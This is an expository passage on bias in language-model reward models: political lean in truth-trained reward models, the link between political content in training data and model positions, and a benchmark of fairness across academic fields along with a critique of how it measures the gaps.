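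A reward model can also lean politically without any training on people's political preferences. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using three model sizes and four datasets of facts. They searched the datasets for political content and removed what they found. They compared the rewards for 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got higher rewards on average. The lean was strong on labour unions and energy but reversed on taxation and the death penalty.

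Fulay and colleagues checked whether wording explained the lean, since false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more negations, for example. A simple model given only short runs of words reproduced the lean for just one of the four datasets. They did not identify the cause. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side's more convincing. The lean may also come from what the base models learned earlier, which removing political facts from the later data would not erase.

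*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the positions expressed in the training data and those the models took across eight policy issues. If the correlation rests on one point per issue, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.98. The datasets used for initial training also contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as those used later. The correlation can't show that the training text caused the models' positions, but it makes the text a strong alternative to the raters as an explanation for them.

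### A benchmark of fairness between groups

Song and colleagues noted that preference data doesn't explicitly account for fairness between groups, and they also tested eight reward models for this kind of fairness. Their groups were academic disciplines, not demographic groups of raters. The researchers took 2,000 titles and abstracts in each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science, from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Each reward model scored the real abstract as a response to a request to write an abstract for that title. Song and colleagues assumed that the experts' abstracts were equally good in every field, so a fair reward model should give each field the same average score.

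In every reward model, average rewards differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are statistically significant, but some of these were substantial. The reported test statistics imply that an abstract's field explained between 3% and 18% of the variance in its reward. Most of the models favoured similar fields, which could reflect shared training data or real differences in how fields write abstracts.

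The benchmark's other main finding, that the best reward models are also the fairest, depends on how it measures the gap between fields. Song and colleagues divided the largest difference between two fields by the model's average reward, but the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. If two fields average 2 and 3, the gap is 40% of the mean. Adding 10 to every reward lowers the gap to 8% without changing any of the model's preferences. Nemotron, the top-ranked reward model at the time, had a gap of 12% by this measure. By the share of variance explained, which doesn't depend on the zero point, it was the second most unequal of the eight models.

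It is also unclear how much such gaps affect users. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine whether answers about economics should get higher rewards than answers about physics. Adding a point to the reward of every economics answer would not change which answer to an economics question scores highest. Users would be worse off if the reward model picked the better of two answers less reliably in economics than in physics, but the benchmark does not test that.
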